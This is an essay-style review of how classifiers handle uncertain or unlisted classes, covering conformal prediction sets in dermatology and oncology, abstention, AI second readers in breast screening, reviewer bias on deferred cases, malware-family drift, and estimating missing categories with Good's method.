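An ecologist can use a camera-trap record identified only to the genus *Cervus*, but a patient learns nothing new from "skin lesion, type uncertain", even though both labels are true.

The grading rules for *SkinFlow* (2026), a system for diagnosing skin diseases, accept a broader diagnosis if it is closely related to the correct one and the treatment is the same or differs only in where on the body it is applied. They reject "dermatitis" and "skin cancer" as too broad to guide care. Eczema and ringworm, for example, can both look like red, scaly patches, but the steroid cream that helps eczema can make ringworm worse, so a diagnosis that covers both doesn't tell the doctor whether the cream is safe to use.

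Medical categories also don't always form a tree as species do. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) groups 22 categories of skin lesion into five classes. Four are benign lesions, melanoma and two other kinds of malignant growth. The fifth, "Other", combines growths of uncertain type, inflammatory and infectious diseases, and overlapping lesions that may include a cancer. A program that replaced an uncertain diagnosis with the broader class "Other" would not help the doctor decide whether to remove the lesion, treat an infection or do nothing.

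A short list of possible diagnoses may be more useful than one broad name. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels, to cancer data, including breast cancer subtypes. When the classifier's best guess was wrong, the set still contained the correct label 79.7% of the time across four tasks. That figure means little without the size of the sets, since a set of every subtype would always contain the right one. In one example, the set contained two subtypes that differ in their level of the protein HER2, plus "indeterminate". A doctor could see that the HER2 level was uncertain and order another test for it before choosing a treatment.

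The set shows what evidence is missing, much like a taxonomist's note on why an identification stopped. Like other conformal sets, it can't contain a disease that isn't among the labels.

There is less evidence on whether doctors make better decisions when a classifier gives a prediction set or abstains. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how prediction sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* found that abstention made the remaining answers more reliable, but leaves the question of how endoscopists act on the withheld cases to future work.

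Another approach is to apply the guarantee to the action instead of the diagnosis. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that chooses actions from prediction sets and tests whether the data support a limit on severe errors. The data supported an overall limit of 5% in two of three imaging settings (COVID-19 and skin lesions), but did not support a limit of 1% in any of them. After correction for the number of claims tested, a 1% limit would have required more severe cases than were available, even if the method had made no errors. Hospitals may have to wait years for enough cases of a severe disease, whereas a moth project can photograph more moths.

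### When there is no time to wait

A moth specimen can go unnamed for years, but a self-driving car that encounters an unfamiliar object must immediately brake, steer or carry on. At 100 kilometres per hour, it travels about 28 metres every second. Likewise, an intrusion detection system that can't classify a network connection must block it or let it through while an analyst investigates.

In both cases the designer has to choose a default action. The cost of abstaining in Chow's rule is then the cost of that action, which may be high. Sudden braking can cause a collision, and blocking a legitimate connection can stop a hospital's records system.

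Medical screening lies between the two, because a patient can usually wait for a second opinion. But someone has to provide it. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured the work this takes, using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two British screening centres. Normally two people read each mammogram, and disagreements go to a further review, called arbitration. One centre also arbitrates cases in which both readers want to recall the woman for more tests.

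The researchers replaced the second reader with an AI system. After they excluded some cases, including those the system could not process, 45,602 women remained.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readings by people | 91,204 | 45,602 | −50% |
| Arbitrations, first centre | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Arbitrations, second centre | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |

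Arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading, and some centres require more senior staff for it. But the AI saved about 25 ordinary readings for every extra arbitration. If an arbitration takes as long as five readings, these counts imply that total reading time fell by about a third. Warren and colleagues put the saving at 40%.

Other studies found a similar trade-off. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, using AI as the second reader cut total reading time by 32.1% but increased arbitration readings by 60.3%. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, conclude that using AI to sort cases by risk consistently halves radiologists' workload, but replacing a reader with AI may just move the work to arbitration.

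Reviewing a flag can also be quick. In one workflow in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI flagged 1,345 cases for an extra look. Readers reviewed about 90% of them at least as fast as they would a routine mammogram. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 flags. In a simulation, a stricter threshold would have cut the flags to 896 and still found ten of the 11 cancers. A museum might well accept 122 checks to find a new species, but it would have to weigh that effort against other ways of looking for one.

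### How well people review flagged cases

A flag helps only if the reviewer makes a better decision than the machine. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitration raised the share of women without cancer who were correctly not recalled from 88.2% to 96.8%. But the reviewers also overruled the AI in 93 cases in which it had correctly recommended recalling a woman with cancer. In 80 of these, doctors found the cancer only later, between screenings or at the next round.

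Not all of the 93 cases were clear human mistakes. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of the women, and in 36 of these cases the AI had pointed to the wrong place. A reviewer who looked there and saw healthy tissue had reason to disagree. In another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer. Showing reviewers the suspicious area makes a flag easier to check, but they may still reject it when the AI has marked the right place.

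Reviewers may treat a machine's opinion more sceptically than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

These mammogram studies mostly concern disagreements and suspicious findings. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested abstention itself in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave each nine cases of acute respiratory failure, drawn from 45 real patients. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each with its own standard treatment, and a patient could have more than one.

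The clinicians worked on the first three cases alone. For the other six, a random half of the group saw all of an AI system's predictions. The other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that the researchers withheld. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and about 89% of those were wrong. The table shows the results for the conditions affected.

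| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the rise in unneeded treatments but not the rise in missed treatments. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference between 55% and 62% was not. Evaluations of abstention usually assume that people decide the withheld cases as well as they would have without the machine, but here they did not.

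Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have distracted clinicians from the withheld ones. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. Unlike a taxonomist's "indet.", the message gave no reason for deferring.

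The mix of flagged cases can affect reviewers too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "not smooth", as if a classifier had deferred them. People for whom 90% of the galaxies were smooth identified the smooth ones correctly 62% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw 50% and 79% for people who saw 10%. People were also less accurate on galaxies that were not smooth when those were in the majority.

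This is the reverse of airport screeners' error of overlooking rare weapons. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a balanced mix and start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. Further analysis supported this explanation but did not prove it. The participants were not experts and received no feedback.

The cases a classifier defers are often skewed toward one class. When the researchers removed most examples of one class from the training data, that class sometimes made up about 90% of the deferred cases. Flagged moth images can be skewed in the other direction, with most showing listed species where unlisted ones are rare. A specialist reviewing them might start to see new species where there are none. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers what mix to expect, which could help.

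### New families of malware

Malware analysts group harmful programs into families that share code or behaviour, much as biologists group organisms. New families appear constantly, so a classifier trained on last year's malware will encounter unlisted ones. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) leaves each family out of training in turn and measures how well two kinds of detector recognise it as unlisted. The table shows four of the eight Android families. The third column is the F1 score a program would get by flagging every sample, calculated from the sample counts.

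| Omitted family | Share of samples from that family | F1 from flagging everything | F1, older method | F1, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | 66% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| DroidKungFu | 56% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| BaseBridge | 36% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| FakeDoc | 17% | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The older method's scores range from 0.38 to 0.87, but much of that range comes from the different shares of unlisted samples. A second collection allows a fairer comparison because two of its families, berbew and mira, each made up 38% of the samples when omitted. Their F1 scores were 0.99 and 0.58. For a third family, sfone, the score was 0.51, below the 0.74 that flagging every sample would have given. As with the five cicadas, a detector can have a good average score and still miss most samples from one family.

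Classifiers without a detector for new families assign new malware to known ones. *AndroTruth* (2025) tests classifiers on later Android malware from families absent from training. One classifier tended to assign the new families to a few known ones, and its most common label accounted for 24% to 33% of the samples.

A malware family can also change between one release of a classifier and the next. Species evolve much more slowly, so a scarlet tiger photographed next summer will look like one photographed last summer. *FARM* (2026) separates new malware families (semantic shift) from evolved versions of known ones (covariate shift). In its scheme, the detector should flag every sample from a new family, but whether it should flag an evolved sample depends on how far the sample has changed.

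The more basic difference is that people who write malware can deliberately design it to defeat a rejection score. Some harmless insects look like wasps, but they evolved to deceive predators, not identification apps. Tests with omitted malware families measure only how well a classifier detects new malware that wasn't designed to evade it, so their detection rates may not hold for malware that was.

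Novelty scores can still help analysts organise their work. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) uses them, alongside other evidence, as one reason to send a program for closer analysis, not as a replacement for a dedicated detector of new families. An ecologist can rely more heavily on a similar score because unlisted moths don't deliberately disguise themselves as listed species.

### Who can count what is missing?

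Taxonomists can check which local species a classifier lacks, and can roughly estimate how many more have no name.

Medicine has catalogues of named diseases, so a developer can check which ones a classifier lacks. *Mind the Rarities* (2026) presents a collection of 6,354 cases covering 2,101 skin conditions, while the skin-growth classifier studied by Kunwor and colleagues has eight labels. But, as with species, a count of diseases doesn't give the share of patients who have an unlisted one. The collection can't be used to estimate that share either, because it was built to cover rare diseases.

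A clinic could apply Good's method to its own records to estimate the share of new patients whose diagnosis is absent from those records. If 40 of its last 1,000 patients each had a diagnosis that no one else in the group shared, the estimate is about 4%. Consecutive patients are probably a fairer sample than the specimens that collectors choose to keep. But the estimate depends on correct diagnoses, because a case of an unrecognised disease recorded under a familiar name is not counted among the 40.

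Future malware families are harder to count than undescribed beetles, which already exist and can be trapped, because next year's malware may not have been written yet. Analysts can measure how often new families have appeared, but that rate can change as soon as criminals find a new way to make money.

Good's method is hard to apply to requests to a language model because it requires a rule for whether two observations belong to the same class, and requests have no agreed classes. Biologists argue about where one species ends and another begins, but they can check a museum specimen or a DNA barcode. A request for a poem about a rental contract could count as poetry, as law, or as a new kind of request. Almost no requests will be new if a developer sorts them into a few broad subjects, but almost all will be if every different wording is its own class.
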